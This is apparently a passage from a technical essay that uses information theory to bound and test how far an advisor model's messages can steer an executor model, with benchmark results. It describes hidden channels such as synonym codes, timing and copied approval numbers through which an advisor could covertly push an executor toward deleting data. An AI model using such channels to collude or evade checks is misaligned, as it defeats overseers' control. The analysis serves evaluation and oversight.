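If p is one in a million, the best 10-bit message leads to B with a probability of at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. At 20 bits the factor is 1,048,576, so the limit exceeds 100% and no longer restricts the probability. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries log2(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, so it could raise the probability to at most 10%. Two tokens carry more than 20 bits and could in principle make B certain.

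A trusted model is usually a more sensible baseline than random text, and it doesn't send all messages equally often. Suppose it sends message m with probability q. The cases in which it sends m and B follows make up a share q × P(B | m) of all cases, and this share can't exceed p. So

P(B | m) ≤ p / q = 2^s × p

where s = log2(1/q) is the surprisal of the message. The first formula is the special case in which every message has a surprisal of b bits. As an example, suppose that a trusted model in the advisor's seat leads to deletion in one run in 10,000. A message that it would send once in 1,024 calls can then lead to deletion in at most about 10% of runs.

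This calculation assumes that the executor responds to a text the same way whoever sends it, and that p and q describe the same moment in the task. A trusted model might write "clean up the old tables" fairly often overall, but almost never while a data migration is half finished. The message has a high surprisal at that moment, so the limit is weak.

Bits add up over repeated messages, because the probability that the baseline source sends a whole series is the product of the probabilities of each message. Two messages with 10 bits of surprisal each allow a factor of 2^20. The same rule applies if the advisor adapts its later messages to the executor's progress, provided the tester computes each message's surprisal given everything that happened before it and uses the largest total that can occur.

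This limit is far too loose to be useful for ordinary advice. 500 tokens of ordinary prose carry about 1,500 bits, which makes the factor about 10^451, so the limit only restricts outcomes whose baseline probability is below one in 10^451.

Much of that surprisal comes from the wording, which may not affect what the executor does. If the executor reacts in the same way to a hundred phrasings of one recommendation, the tester can add up their probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose the trusted model would recommend the French tax rules, in some phrasing, in one call out of 200. Then any of those phrasings can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 200, even if the exact sentence has a surprisal of 80 bits. This limit is much tighter, but someone has to test whether the executor does react in the same way to all the phrasings. It won't if it shares a code with the advisor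 in which the choice of synonym carries meaning.

A message may also achieve far less than the limit. It reaches the limit when the outcome follows that message and no other, as with a password. If the executor deletes the backups in one run in a million whatever anyone writes, no message of any length changes that probability. The calculation can therefore show that a very short message is harmless, but not that a long one is dangerous.

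Security researchers use the same ratio to measure how much an eavesdropper learns. *Information Leakage in Index Coding* (2022) divides the eavesdropper's chance of guessing a secret after seeing a message by its chance before, and defines leakage as the logarithm of the result. An executor is in a similar position when the advisor has a target that nobody else has told the executor about. The advice raises the executor's chance of hitting that target, and the number of bits in the advice limits the increase.

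### How many goals fit in a message

To measure control, a tester needs to vary the target. Suppose the tester draws a goal G at random, perhaps one of 1,024 database designs, and tells only the advisor. The draw has nothing to do with the situation X, which includes the transcript and the state of the files. The advisor knows G and X and sends a message M of b bits. The executor then produces a result Y. However well the advisor understands the situation, the result reveals at most b bits about the goal:

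I(G;Y) ≤ I(G;Y | X) ≤ I(G;M | X) ≤ b

The first step holds because G and X are independent, so knowing the situation can't make the result less informative about the goal. The second holds because, in a given situation, the goal can affect the result only through the message. The last holds because a message of b bits can't convey more than b bits about anything.

If the situation and the executor's random choices are fixed, each message leads to exactly one result, so a b-bit message can lead to at most 2^b results. With 3 bits, the advisor can reach at most eight of the 1,024 designs. If the tester draws the target uniformly at random, the executor has at most an 8 in 1,024 (0.8%) chance of building it, compared with 0.1% if the advisor sends nothing. Building the target every time takes 10 bits.

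A message's length limits how many alternatives the advisor can choose between, not how specific each one is. One bit can decide which of two particular 40,000-line programs gets written, if the executor would write one on reading "yes" and the other on reading "no". An advisor with a single bit can therefore fully control which of two outcomes happens, but it cannot produce a third.

The number of possible results also sets a limit. If an executor reads 500 tokens of advice but always ends up with one of four designs, the result reveals at most 2 bits about the advisor's goal. A theorem in *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015) has the same form. An attacker who can only ever sort a system's secrets into K classes learns at most log2 K bits, and learns that much when the classes are equally likely.

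The limit applies to the whole advice channel, including the timing and length of messages. If an advisor may give one warning during a task of 100 steps and chooses when to give it, the timing alone can carry 6.6 bits, even if the warning is blank. The limit also assumes that the advisor has no other route to the executor. A file address in the advice can give the executor a million bits from elsewhere, but the advisor can choose among only as many files as there are addresses it can send. If the advisor wrote one of those files through an earlier executor after learning the goal, the file's contents count as part of the message.

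The table applies both limits to channels of different sizes. To make the rows comparable, it assumes the outcome has a baseline probability of one in a million in every row. This isn't realistic, because a list of 103 sensible directives will usually make the outcomes it mentions much more likely than that.

| What the advisor can send | Bits | Highest possible probability of the outcome | Most goals it can choose among |
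|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" or "continue" | 1 | 2 in a million | 2 |
| One of 103 directives | 6.7 | About 1 in 10,000 | 103 |
| One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 16.6 | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
| Two such tokens | 33.2 | No limit | 10 billion |
| 500 tokens of ordinary prose | About 1,500 | No limit | About 10^451 |

### What knowledge of the situation adds

An advisor that has read the transcript can fit its advice to the situation. The best-known result on how much this knowledge can help comes from physics and applies to controllers of any kind. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) compares controllers that act without looking at a system with controllers that measure it first. Engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control, but "blind" and "sighted" are easier to remember.

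The system starts in a random state X, the controller takes an action A, and the system ends in a state Y. Touchette and Lloyd measured success by the fall in entropy, H(X) − H(Y). Entropy is the uncertainty about a state in bits, so a string that is equally likely to be any of 32 has an entropy of 5 bits. Their theorem is

ΔH ≤ ΔH(best blind policy) + I(X;A)

A controller that can observe the system's state can remove as much uncertainty as the best controller that can't, plus at most one bit for each bit of information its actions carry about the initial state.

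Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can flip the state or leave it alone. If both states are equally likely, a blind controller can't make the result any more predictable. A controller that sees the state can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the system always ends at 0 and one bit of uncertainty disappears. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, adds a sensor that makes mistakes. If the sensor misreads the state one time in ten, the controller has 0.53 bits of information about the state and removes the same amount of uncertainty.

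In a game with five-bit strings, a computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings at random and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible.

- A player who sees nothing does best by entering any string other than 00000. This leaves an output entropy of 4.937 bits.
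- A player who sees the first bit can copy it and guess the rest, for instance by entering the bit followed by 1111. The entropy falls to 4.851 bits.
- Seeing two bits brings it down to 4.637, and seeing four brings it down to 2.83.
- A player who sees all five bits always matches the string, so the output is certain and its entropy is zero.

Seeing the first bit removes less than a tenth of a bit here, while seeing the fifth alone removes 2.83 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total reduction, not the gain from each successive bit. A player who sees nothing can remove at most one bit in this game, which happens if the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111 and the player always enters 11111. The limit for a player who sees five bits is therefore 1 + 5 = 6 bits, and the player achieves 5.

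The proof treats a sighted controller as a collection of blind ones. In the cases where it chooses a particular action, it behaves exactly like a blind controller that always chooses that action, so it can't reduce the entropy of those cases by more than the best blind controller could. The rest of its advantage comes from sorting the cases by action, which reduces entropy by I(X;A) on average.

The theorem's blind term has to be the best that a blind policy could do on any mixture of states, because the cases that the controller sorts under one action may look nothing like the original mixture. This favors blind policies, sometimes so much that the theorem is useless. Suppose a person wants to be outdoors and suitably dressed every day, and rain and sunshine are equally likely. Staying at home every day gives the same result whatever the weather, so a blind policy already removes all uncertainty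 about the result. The theorem then can't show that someone who takes an umbrella exactly when it rains must know anything about the weather.

Advice to an obedient executor has the same problem. Let X be the state of a project when the executor asks for help, A the advice and Y the state afterwards. If A is "Delete everything in the folder", Y is an empty folder whatever X was, so the best blind policy removes all the uncertainty about Y and the theorem sets no further limit. An adviser can wreck a project without knowing anything about it, so a limit that depends on the adviser's knowledge won't protect against such advice.

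The theorem also covers only one act of control. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) restates it as a limit on a single act, and mentions a similar result about the physical entropy of a system for repeated acts. Analyzing an executor that consults its advisor three times, with a new transcript each time, requires a version of the theorem for repeated acts.

### Limits for advisors that have a goal

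Entropy measures how spread out the results are, not whether anyone wants them. An advisor whose advice made every run crash with the same error message would get a perfect score. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that controlling a system "requires more than limiting its entropy", but they call the ability to limit it a prerequisite. This is reasonable for keeping a machine stable but less convincing for playing poker, where the best strategy may be to raise, call or fold at random with the same hand. In their longer paper, they allow for other measures, such as the distance to a target point or the difference between the system's distribution and a target distribution.

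Replacing entropy with a score doesn't work if the rest of the theorem stays the same, because the information term then never matters. The expected gain in score is an average over pairs of a state and an action, so it can't exceed the largest gain of any pair. A blind policy that may assume any starting state can reach that maximum by assuming the state in that pair and taking the matching action, so no sighted policy can beat it.

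Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, avoid this by fixing the task in advance. They define how much task-relevant information a robot's sensor provides and prove that this quantity limits the expected reward any controller can achieve in a one-step decision. They extend the limit to tasks with several steps by working from one step to the next. Their examples include catching a falling object and avoiding obstacles with a noisy depth sensor, and in each they compare the limit with the performance of actual controllers. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (2026) takes up the same subject.

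A standard inequality from the same family is simple enough to use by hand. Let r be the success rate of the best blind advice over the situations that really occur, and s the higher success rate of advice that depends on the situation. Then

s log2(s/r) + (1 − s) log2[(1 − s)/(1 − r)] ≤ I(X;A)

If the best fixed advice repairs a failed service in 1% of cases and an advisor raises that to 90%, the advisor's messages must carry at least 5.5 bits about what is wrong. In the umbrella example, the best blind policy is to dress for the same weather every day, which is right half the time, so being right every day takes at least one bit. The inequality applies here because r refers to the real mixture of situations and to success at the actual goal.

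Another version of the theorem scores the results by how far their distribution is from a target distribution, so it also applies to the poker player, whose target is spread out. Its limit has much the same form as Touchette and Lloyd's, plus a correction term.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much ideal behaviour reveals about the world. They regard Touchette and Lloyd's model as simplified because it covers only a fall in entropy over one step. In their own model, the world has n states with m possible actions in each, and the actions lead to new states with unknown probabilities. An agent receives rewards that depend on the states it visits. They prove that learning which policy is optimal gives exactly n log2 m bits of information about the world. This holds for any rewards that aren't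 the same in every state.

With n states and m actions, there are m^n policies, each assigning an action to every state. To someone who knows nothing about the world, every policy is equally likely to be the best, because for any world in which one policy is best, swapping the effects of two actions produces an equally likely world in which a different policy is best. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about a million policies, so naming the best one takes 20 bits.

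An advisor needs 3,322 bits to tell an ignorant executor which of 10 actions to take in each of 1,000 states. That is more information than 500 tokens of ordinary prose carry. Harwood and colleagues assume that nobody knows anything in advance about the effects of actions, so their figure would be far too high for a capable executor, which already knows what to do in most states.

### A password that opens a million-bit channel

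The alignment researcher John Wentworth once conjectured that a system that observes n additional bits about its environment can perform at most n additional bits of optimisation. His measure of optimisation is similar to the one used in the limit on goals. Someone gives the system a random goal, the system acts, and the number of bits of optimisation is the number of bits of information the outcome reveals about the goal.

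The conjecture holds in his first example, where one bit of observation allows one bit of optimisation. The action, the observation and the outcome are one bit each, and the outcome is 0 if the action matches the observation and 1 if it doesn't. The odds of each outcome stay at 50/50 if the system acts without seeing the observed bit, but it can produce either outcome if it sees the bit first.

Wentworth then found a counterexample himself. In it, a channel can carry a million bits but is protected by a random 50-bit password. The system submits a password along with a million-bit message, and the outcome is the message if the password is right and zero otherwise. A system that doesn't know the password guesses it with probability 2^−50, so on average it gets about a billionth of a bit through. A system that has seen the password gets all million bits through, so 50 bits of knowledge can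 produce a gain of a million bits.

One bit of knowledge can be enough for a large gain, such as roughly doubling the capacity of a channel. Suppose a sender transmits a 100-digit binary number, and a coin toss decides whether only odd or only even numbers get through. A sender who has seen the coin can set the last digit to match it and convey 99 bits with the other digits, while one who hasn't loses half the messages and conveys about 50 bits.

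Wentworth's counterexample doesn't break the limit on goals, because the limit depends on how many bits the advisor sends, not how many it knows. In the example, the sender transmits a million bits plus a password, and the outcome reveals a million bits about the goal, slightly less than the length of the transmission. Knowing the password affects how much of the transmission takes effect, but can't make it carry more bits than were sent. If the same channel accepted only 60 bits in total, an advisor would use 50 for the password and have 10 left, enough to choose among 1,024 goals.

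The limit on probability also holds. A random source would include the right password once in 2^50 attempts, so a message containing it has a surprisal of at least 50 bits, and the limit allows that message to multiply an outcome's probability by 2^50 or more.

Most things don't respond dramatically to a secret phrase, but locks do, and an executor can contain one. Suppose its instructions allow it to delete customer data only if the advice cites the correct five-digit approval number. An advisor that hasn't seen the number has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing it, so nearly everything it writes about deletion has no effect. If the number appears in the transcript, an advisor that reads the transcript, as Anthropic's does, can copy it, and the rest of its advice about deletion can then take effect.

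Less formal conditions work in a similar way. An executor may reject a risky step unless the advice gives a reason that fits the project, such as the name of the test that the step would repair. The reason takes few bits to write, but only an advisor that has read the project can write it. An assessor who limits the length of the advice but not what the advisor can read may therefore be controlling the less important of the two. Hiding the transcript from the advisor would also make the advice much worse.

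### Whether a switch deserves only one bit of credit

One could object that most of the influence in these examples comes from whoever set up the situation. Suppose a button opens or closes a hundred doors at once. The doors could be open or closed in 2^100 ways, and pressing the button brings about exactly one of them, so the press appears to exert 100 bits of influence. But whoever wired the doors together had already reduced the possibilities to two, so the wiring accounts for 99 bits and the button for one. By the same reasoning, the password holder contributes little, because somebody else built the million-bit channel and arranged for it to open.

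Applied to advisors, the objection is that it is a mistake to credit the advisor with the power of the whole system. The executor's developers put enormous effort into producing a model that can write any of thousands of programs, and an advisor that selects which one to write adds a few bits at the end.

This is correct as accounting, and the limit on goals also gives one bit for the button. But the person at the button still decides whether the doors open. If they had chosen otherwise, all hundred doors would be in the opposite position, however much effort went into the wiring. Leverage measures that kind of difference, regardless of who taught the executor to do the work.

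Another form of the objection counts what the user of the switch must already know. A thief needs perhaps 40 bits for the stolen login to a rich player's account in an online game. To use the account, the thief must also know the game, and a full description of its rules would take far more bits than the theft seems to yield. One reply is that rules are usually regular, so a short description can cover many cases. An advisor also needs to know less than the thief, because it can leave the rules to the executor. For example, it can recommend a database system that it couldn't install itself, and the executor will look up the commands.

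The objection is right that a large and specific result is poor evidence that the advisor is skilled or has a purpose. If an executor was going to build one of two systems, and one of them sends customer data abroad, a coin flip in place of the advisor would choose that one half the time. A tester can learn a lot about the executor from the 40,000 lines of working code, but almost nothing about the advisor. To learn about the advisor's aims, the tester has to observe many of its choices and find that they tend to favor the same kind of outcome.

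The comparison with a switch breaks down when the executor is very capable. The person who wires a switch chooses what both of its positions do, but an executor that follows plain language can be told to do nearly anything it knows how to do, and its developers never listed those actions. The developers supplied most of the bits, but they didn't thereby limit the advisor to a few acceptable alternatives. An advisor writing ordinary prose can choose from up to 10^451 messages, and neither the developers nor an assessor can check what each one would make the executor do.

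Developers can still make some outcomes impossible. If the executor's permissions prevent it from deleting the backups, then p is exactly zero, and 2^b × 0 is zero for a message of any length. An outcome that never appeared in testing may still have a p above zero. After 3,000 baseline runs without a deletion, a tester can be about 95% confident that p is below one in 1,000. If p is one in 1,000, the limit on probability exceeds 1, and so rules nothing out, once a message has 10 bits of surprisal.

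## Testing how far advice moves an executor

Once the advice is a few hundred tokens long, the limits from information theory rule out almost nothing, so testers have to run a particular advisor and executor together to learn what one can get the other to do. Most published tests compare the executor's score with and without the advisor, which is the right comparison for a customer deciding whether to pay for one. To measure leverage and control, the tester also has to choose an outcome for the advisor to aim for and check how often the executor reaches it.

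### A test with random goals

A test could start with an executor that is about to build a customer database for which any of four designs, A to D, would work.

1. Collect a few hundred tasks of this kind and save each one, with its transcript and files, at the point where the executor asks for advice.
2. For each run, draw one of the four designs at random, whatever the task, and tell only the advisor which one to aim for.
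3. Pass the advice to the executor and let it finish the job in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the system where mistakes do no harm.
4. Have a script, or a person who doesn't know which design the tester drew, record what the executor built. Anything other than the four designs gets a label of its own.
5. Rerun the saved tasks with no advice, with baseline messages, and with advice that the advisor wrote for the same design but a different task.

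The runs without advice show what the executor would have built anyway. Baseline messages, perhaps from a trusted model that isn't steering toward any design, show how much changes just because the executor read a sensible message. Advice borrowed from another task shows how much the advisor gains from reading the current task's transcript. If borrowed advice works as well as advice written for the task, a fixed sentence such as "use design D" might too, and hiding the transcript from the advisor would do little to reduce its influence.

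Suppose that with baseline messages the executor builds A in 60% of runs and D in 5%. When the advisor aims for A, the executor builds A in 98% of runs, and when it aims for D, the executor builds D in 90%. The advisor succeeds more often with A, but its advice raises the probability of A by only 38 percentage points, compared with 85 for D. A tester who looked only at the success rates would credit the advisor for runs in which the executor would have built A anyway.

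The average effect of advice should include runs in which the executor never asks for it. *How to Train Your Advisor* considered letting the executor call the advisor as a tool, but found that frontier models rarely did so. If advice moves the result by 85 points but the executor asks for it in only one run out of 20, the average effect is about 4 points. It makes sense to measure the effect twice, once with the executor free to ask and once with advice in every run.

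Anthropic's advisor tool is awkward to test this way. A developer can address the advisor in the system prompt or the user's message, but the executor reads both, so it would learn the goal directly instead of through the advice. A simulated advisor is easier to build, using ordinary calls to the same two models and giving the advisor a private instruction. It will lack the standing instructions Anthropic gives the real advisor, which could change the result somewhat.

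The test measures what the advisor can bring about when someone gives it a target. It does not show whether the advisor would ever choose a target itself. A low result also does not show that the executor is hard to steer, because this advisor may have written unconvincing advice or declined the goal, and another might do better.

### From success rates to bits

A standard result called Fano's inequality converts the success rate into bits. Suppose there are K equally likely goals, and someone who sees only the finished work guesses the goal wrongly in a share ε of runs. Then

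I(G;Y) ≥ log2 K − h(ε) − ε log2(K − 1)

where G is the goal, Y is the outcome and h(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. The guesser starts with log2 K bits of uncertainty. After seeing the work, the guesser is still unsure whether the guess is right, which is worth at most h(ε) bits. If it is wrong, which happens in a share ε of runs, the goal could be any of the other K − 1. With four designs and a 95% success rate, the outcome reveals at least 1.63 of the 2 bits in the goal.

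This figure can be misleading without the success rate for each goal beside it. Suppose the advisor always gets A, B or C when it aims for them, but the executor builds A whenever the advisor aims for D. The outcome carries 1.5 bits about the goal, which suggests considerable control, yet the advisor can't produce D. The outcome can even carry the full 2 bits when the advisor never succeeds, for example if aiming for A always produces B, aiming for B produces C, aiming for C produces D, and aiming for D produces A. Such an advisor has leverage but not control, at least until someone notices the pattern and relabels the goals.

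Small samples create a different problem, because even unrelated goals and outcomes will seem to match a little by chance. If a tester estimates the mutual information directly from a table of counts, K goals, L possible outcomes and N runs produce a false reading of roughly

(K − 1)(L − 1) / (2N ln 2)

bits. With ten goals, ten outcomes and 100 runs, that is about 0.6 bits from nothing. With 1,000 runs it is about 0.06. The tester can check for this by shuffling the goal labels among the finished runs and recalculating, since any information that remains after the shuffle must be noise. It also helps to spread the runs over many tasks. A thousand runs from one saved transcript give a precise answer about that transcript and a poor one about the next.

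### Empowerment

Someone might prefer a measure that doesn't require a list of goals. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005 for robots and simulated organisms, is the largest amount of information that a system's outputs can carry about later states of the world. For an advisor in situation x, it is

E(x) = max I(M;Y | x)

where M is the message and the maximum is over every possible way of mixing messages. A robot in an open field has high empowerment because its different movements lead to different places. A robot stuck in a ditch has almost none.

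It lies between the information that the random-goal test measures and the earlier limit of b bits for a b-bit message:

I(G;Y | x) ≤ E(x) ≤ b

The random-goal test measures how much information this advisor conveys to the outcome, while empowerment measures how much the best possible advisor could convey. Empowerment therefore doesn't fall to zero, as mutual information does, when an advisor always sends the same message. In the earlier example, the executor deletes a database in 5% of runs after one message and 85% after another. The empowerment from those two messages is about 0.55 bits, whichever one the advisor usually sends.

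Empowerment has two drawbacks for an assessor. Nobody can try every message, so the assessor has to fix a list of perhaps a hundred, run each one many times and calculate the maximum over that list, which gives only a lower bound on empowerment. The more serious drawback is that empowerment, like the other measures in bits, ignores the stakes. An executor that copies the advice into a text file gives the advisor hundreds of bits of empowerment but no power worth worrying about. Empowerment could still be useful for comparing how responsive the same executor is to advice in general under two sets of instructions. The test with named goals is better for judging a particular danger.

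### An advisor trained on the executor's results

The most detailed published evidence comes from *How to Train Your Advisor*, which trains an advisor by rewarding it according to the executor's result. The advisor is a small open model, in most experiments a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and the executor is usually a commercial model. The advisor writes several pieces of advice for each problem, and the executor attempts the problem once with each. The training algorithm then compares the scores of these attempts and makes the advisor more likely to give advice like the pieces that led to higher scores.

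From the advisor's side, the executor is part of the environment. If three of eight pieces of advice lead to a correct tax return, training favours those three, even if a human reader would have found others more sensible. The researchers estimate that training on 200 problems takes 32,000 calls to the executor, with eight pieces of advice per problem and 20 passes through the set, so they trained the advisor with cheap executors and then used the trained advisor with expensive ones.

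The experiments used three arrangements. In the simplest, the advisor gave its advice before the executor started. For tax problems, the executor made a first attempt, the advisor commented on it and the executor revised it. For software tasks, the advisor wrote again after every five steps. The table gives the main results.

| Task and measure | Executor | Alone | With trained advisor | Same executor as in training? |
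|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, correct | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 76.8% | Yes |
| Tax returns, correct | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% | No |
| Translation, similarity score | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 | Yes |
| Translation, similarity score | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | No |
| Translation, similarity score | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 | No |
| Software repairs, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 14.4 | Yes |
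| Software repairs, average steps | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 | No |
| Software repairs, average steps | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 | No |

GPT-5.2's gain on tax problems is the largest for a frontier model, but it is based on the fewest cases. The executor gets a person's tax details and the filing instructions, and has to calculate what the person owes. There are only 25 test problems, all from the easiest level of the benchmark, so the improvement of 18.4 percentage points amounts to between four and five problems. The percentages are consistent with five runs of each problem. Repeated runs average out the executor's randomness, but they don't make the 25 problems more typical of tax returns in general. The paper's 27.4% improvement is the same gain measured relative to the starting score. An abstract of *How to Train Your Advisor* on the website of ICML, the conference that published it, gives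 71% for GPT-5, which is a different model, so the two figures can't be combined.

In the translation task, the executor translates Kalamang, a language with very little written material, into English. The score measures how closely the letters in the output match a reference translation, and a human expert gets 51.6. With GPT-4o mini as the executor, the advisor closed most of the gap to the expert. With GPT-5 it added 1.6 points, a small but statistically significant gain. The researchers attribute the small gain to GPT-5 already knowing most of what the advisor had to teach. If they are right, this advice works by supplying facts rather than by selecting among things the executor can already do.

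A separate experiment on the same task compares advice with changing the executor's weights. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter advisor for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen executor, then trained the same executor directly. Advice raised the score from 31.2 to 39.0 without changing the executor, and direct training raised it to 42.4, so advice achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training. Both scores were still rising when training ended. This is better evidence of what text can do than the experiments with trained vectors, because an ordinary advisor can send all of the advice used here. But the advisor wrote a new message for each sentence, so the result does not show that one short message can replace direct training.

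For the software tasks, all from a single Python library, the reward was zero if the executor failed to repair the fault. If it succeeded, the reward was

0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps) / 40

A repair in 20 steps earned 0.75, and one in 10 steps earned 0.875. Gemini 3 Pro's average fell by 5.4 steps, or 17%, with no loss in the share of faults it repaired. The paper's abstract gives 24.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, but that percentage matches the fall from 19.1 to 14.4 steps with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

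In these runs, the executor's response to the same aim also depended on how the aim was conveyed. Adding a request for efficiency to Gemini 2.5 Flash's own instructions did not detectably change its speed or success rate. When an untrained advisor that had been told about the aim wrote the advice, the average number of steps fell to 13.7, but the share of successful repairs also fell, from 61.2% to 52.6%. Training the advisor restored the success rate and kept nearly all of the gain in speed, though a tester who looked only at the step count would have preferred the untrained advisor.

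In one example, the advisor gave a four-part plan with sample code before training. After training, it told the executor to start by inspecting one property and gave it a search command to run. The advisor had no tools, but it was telling the executor exactly what to type. The trained advice was also much shorter, which is a small reason not to treat length as a sign of influence.

The one clear failure was on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, where 20 passes of training produced no significant improvement in the executor, GPT-4o mini. The researchers conclude that the advisor had nothing to teach it, which is a sensible reading of the score. But the executor may still have followed the advice, which could have changed its method on every problem without changing how many answers were right.

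*Matryoshka Pilot* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to guide a large one in a similar way, by breaking a complex task into intermediate steps. It also reports better results on long tasks, so the general finding doesn't depend on one research group.

### Steering towards a preference the executor can't see

Three further experiments in *How to Train Your Advisor* come closer to a test with random goals. In two of them, the executor writes book and film reviews for five named users, each with a hidden preference. For example, one user wants ten-word reviews and another wants 1,000 words. The advisor sees the user's name and the task. In the prompts the paper prints for the length experiment, the executor gets the task, the advice and an instruction to follow it. The advisor isn't told the preferences but learns them from the rewards during training, so by the end each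 name specifies a goal that only the advisor can interpret.

The trained advisor averaged 0.94 out of 1 on length, which is the score it would get if every review missed by about 6%. On reading level, 99.6% of reviews suited the user. In the third experiment, students differed in whether they liked questions in a worked solution and whether they liked to see several methods. The advisor averaged 0.948 there. Methods that search for one good fixed prompt did little better than no optimisation.

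If the five users' reading levels were all different and came up equally often, the inequality above would give

log2 5 − h(0.004) − 0.004 × log2 4 = 2.32 − 0.04 − 0.01 ≈ 2.28 bits

out of a possible 2.32. But the paper names elementary school, high school and college professor only as examples, and doesn't give the number of distinct levels. If two of the five users shared a level, the figure would fall to about 1.88 bits, and with three levels split two, two and one it would be about 1.48.

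The marking weakens the inference further. GPT-5 mini judged whether each review matched the level its user wanted, but didn't have to identify which of the five levels the review was written for. A lenient judge might accept the same review for both a high-school student and a college student, and a judge that accepted every review would produce a score of 100% regardless of how well the reviews matched.

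To settle this, the judge could mark the finished reviews again, each against the level of a randomly chosen user. If r is the pass rate on this second marking and s is the original pass rate, the earlier inequality for success with and without knowledge of the situation gives the minimum information the reviews carry about the user's level. If r is 20%, as it would be with five levels that never overlap, the minimum is again 2.28 bits. At 40% it falls to 1.28 bits, and at 60% to 0.70. In the paper, GPT-5's reward without the advisor was 40% to 60% across the three personalisation tasks. If its reward for reading level was in that range, the levels overlapped or some users shared one, because a review written without knowing the user should otherwise suit only one user in five. The reading-level result therefore probably shows less than 2.28 bits, but it is still strong evidence that the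 executor followed the advice.

With only five users, scores could demonstrate at most 2.32 bits. The researchers also tried the length task with 100 users, which allows up to 6.6 bits, and the average reward rose from 0.62 without an advisor to 0.85 with one. Giving the executor a list of all 100 preferences raised the reward only to 0.63. The list contained the needed information, but the executor evidently used it poorly, whereas a single sentence about the length of the current review worked. An advisor that picks out the relevant fact can therefore influence an executor much more than a longer document containing that fact.

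Telling the advisor what kind of preference to learn sped up its training but wasn't necessary. It learned the task in five passes when its prompt mentioned length. Without that hint, it had reached 0.75 after five passes and caught up at 0.94 after 20. An advisor can therefore learn to steer an outcome that nobody mentioned to it, as long as its reward depends on that outcome.

The advisors kept most of their influence when GPT-5, which they had never advised in training, replaced GPT-4o mini as the executor. Rewards stayed at 85% or more of the maximum, but the scores for length and worked solutions were lower than with GPT-4o mini. The researchers attribute the drop to advice tailored to the original executor. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the executor, the length advisor raised the reward from 0.43 to 0.84. An effect that survives a change of executor probably comes mostly from the meaning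 of the advice, so rewording the advice without changing its meaning might remove little of the effect.

### Anthropic's benchmark results

Anthropic's figures come from advisors that, as far as its documents show, were not trained for a particular executor. The largest gain is on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Anthropic reports that Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as its advisor. On 1,266 questions, that is about 270 more correct answers, far too many to be due to chance. Both runs had extended reasoning turned off and used the same web tools, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. The advised Haiku still scored 29% below Sonnet alone, which implies a score of about 58% for Sonnet, so the advice closed a little over half the gap between Haiku and Sonnet.

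Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.7 percentage points from the same advisor on a set of 300 software problems in nine programming languages, averaged over five trials. This comparison is harder to interpret because Sonnet alone could use extended reasoning, while the advised Sonnet had it turned off and was given Anthropic's suggested coding instructions. The smaller gain fits Anthropic's general observation, in its documentation, that the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's. The advisor's leverage may not shrink at the same rate, because an executor that already gets most problems right has few errors for the advice to fix but might still adopt a different database design if the advisor recommended one.

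The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports Anthropic's figures for a newer pair, with Sonnet 5 as the executor and the more expensive Fable 5 as the advisor. The pair reached about 92% of Fable 5's own score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, and the executor asked for advice roughly once per task. That was evidently enough for a strong result, but we would need to know Sonnet 5's score alone to tell how much the advice contributed.

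None of these comparisons includes baseline messages, so part of each gain could come from the executor pausing to review its progress. Customers can test this because Anthropic lets models of equal capability advise each other. If a Sonnet executor gains nearly as much from a Sonnet advisor as from a stronger model, the stronger model's judgement accounts for little of the gain.

The same advisor can help or hurt an executor depending on when the executor consults it. Anthropic's reminder to consult the advisor early helped Haiku, but on tasks where executors would otherwise have made their first call at the seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 percentage points. Anthropic suggests that an early call gives the advisor little context and can replace a better call later. Likewise, a stricter instruction to consult the advisor raised Haiku's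 pass rate on coding by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on a browsing benchmark by about 4 points.

### How executors respond to bad advice

Good advice corrects some wrong answers and bad advice spoils some right ones, and the change in average score is the difference between the two. Suppose an executor solves 65 of 100 problems alone and 77 with an advisor. The advice may have corrected 12 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 30 and spoiled 18. In the second case, the executor accepts much more of the advice, including the mistakes, so a bad advisor could do far more damage.

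The tax experiment in *How to Train Your Advisor* allows a rough estimate of how many correct answers an untrained advisor spoiled. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone and 52.0% with the advisor, whose advice it read after making a first attempt. If that attempt was as good as its work alone, the revision spoiled at least about a fifth of the correct answers, and more if it also corrected some wrong ones. For example, if it corrected a tenth of the wrong answers, it spoiled about a quarter of the correct ones. With a trained advisor in the same setup, the executor scored 76.8%, so under the same assumption the revision corrected at least a third of the wrong answers.

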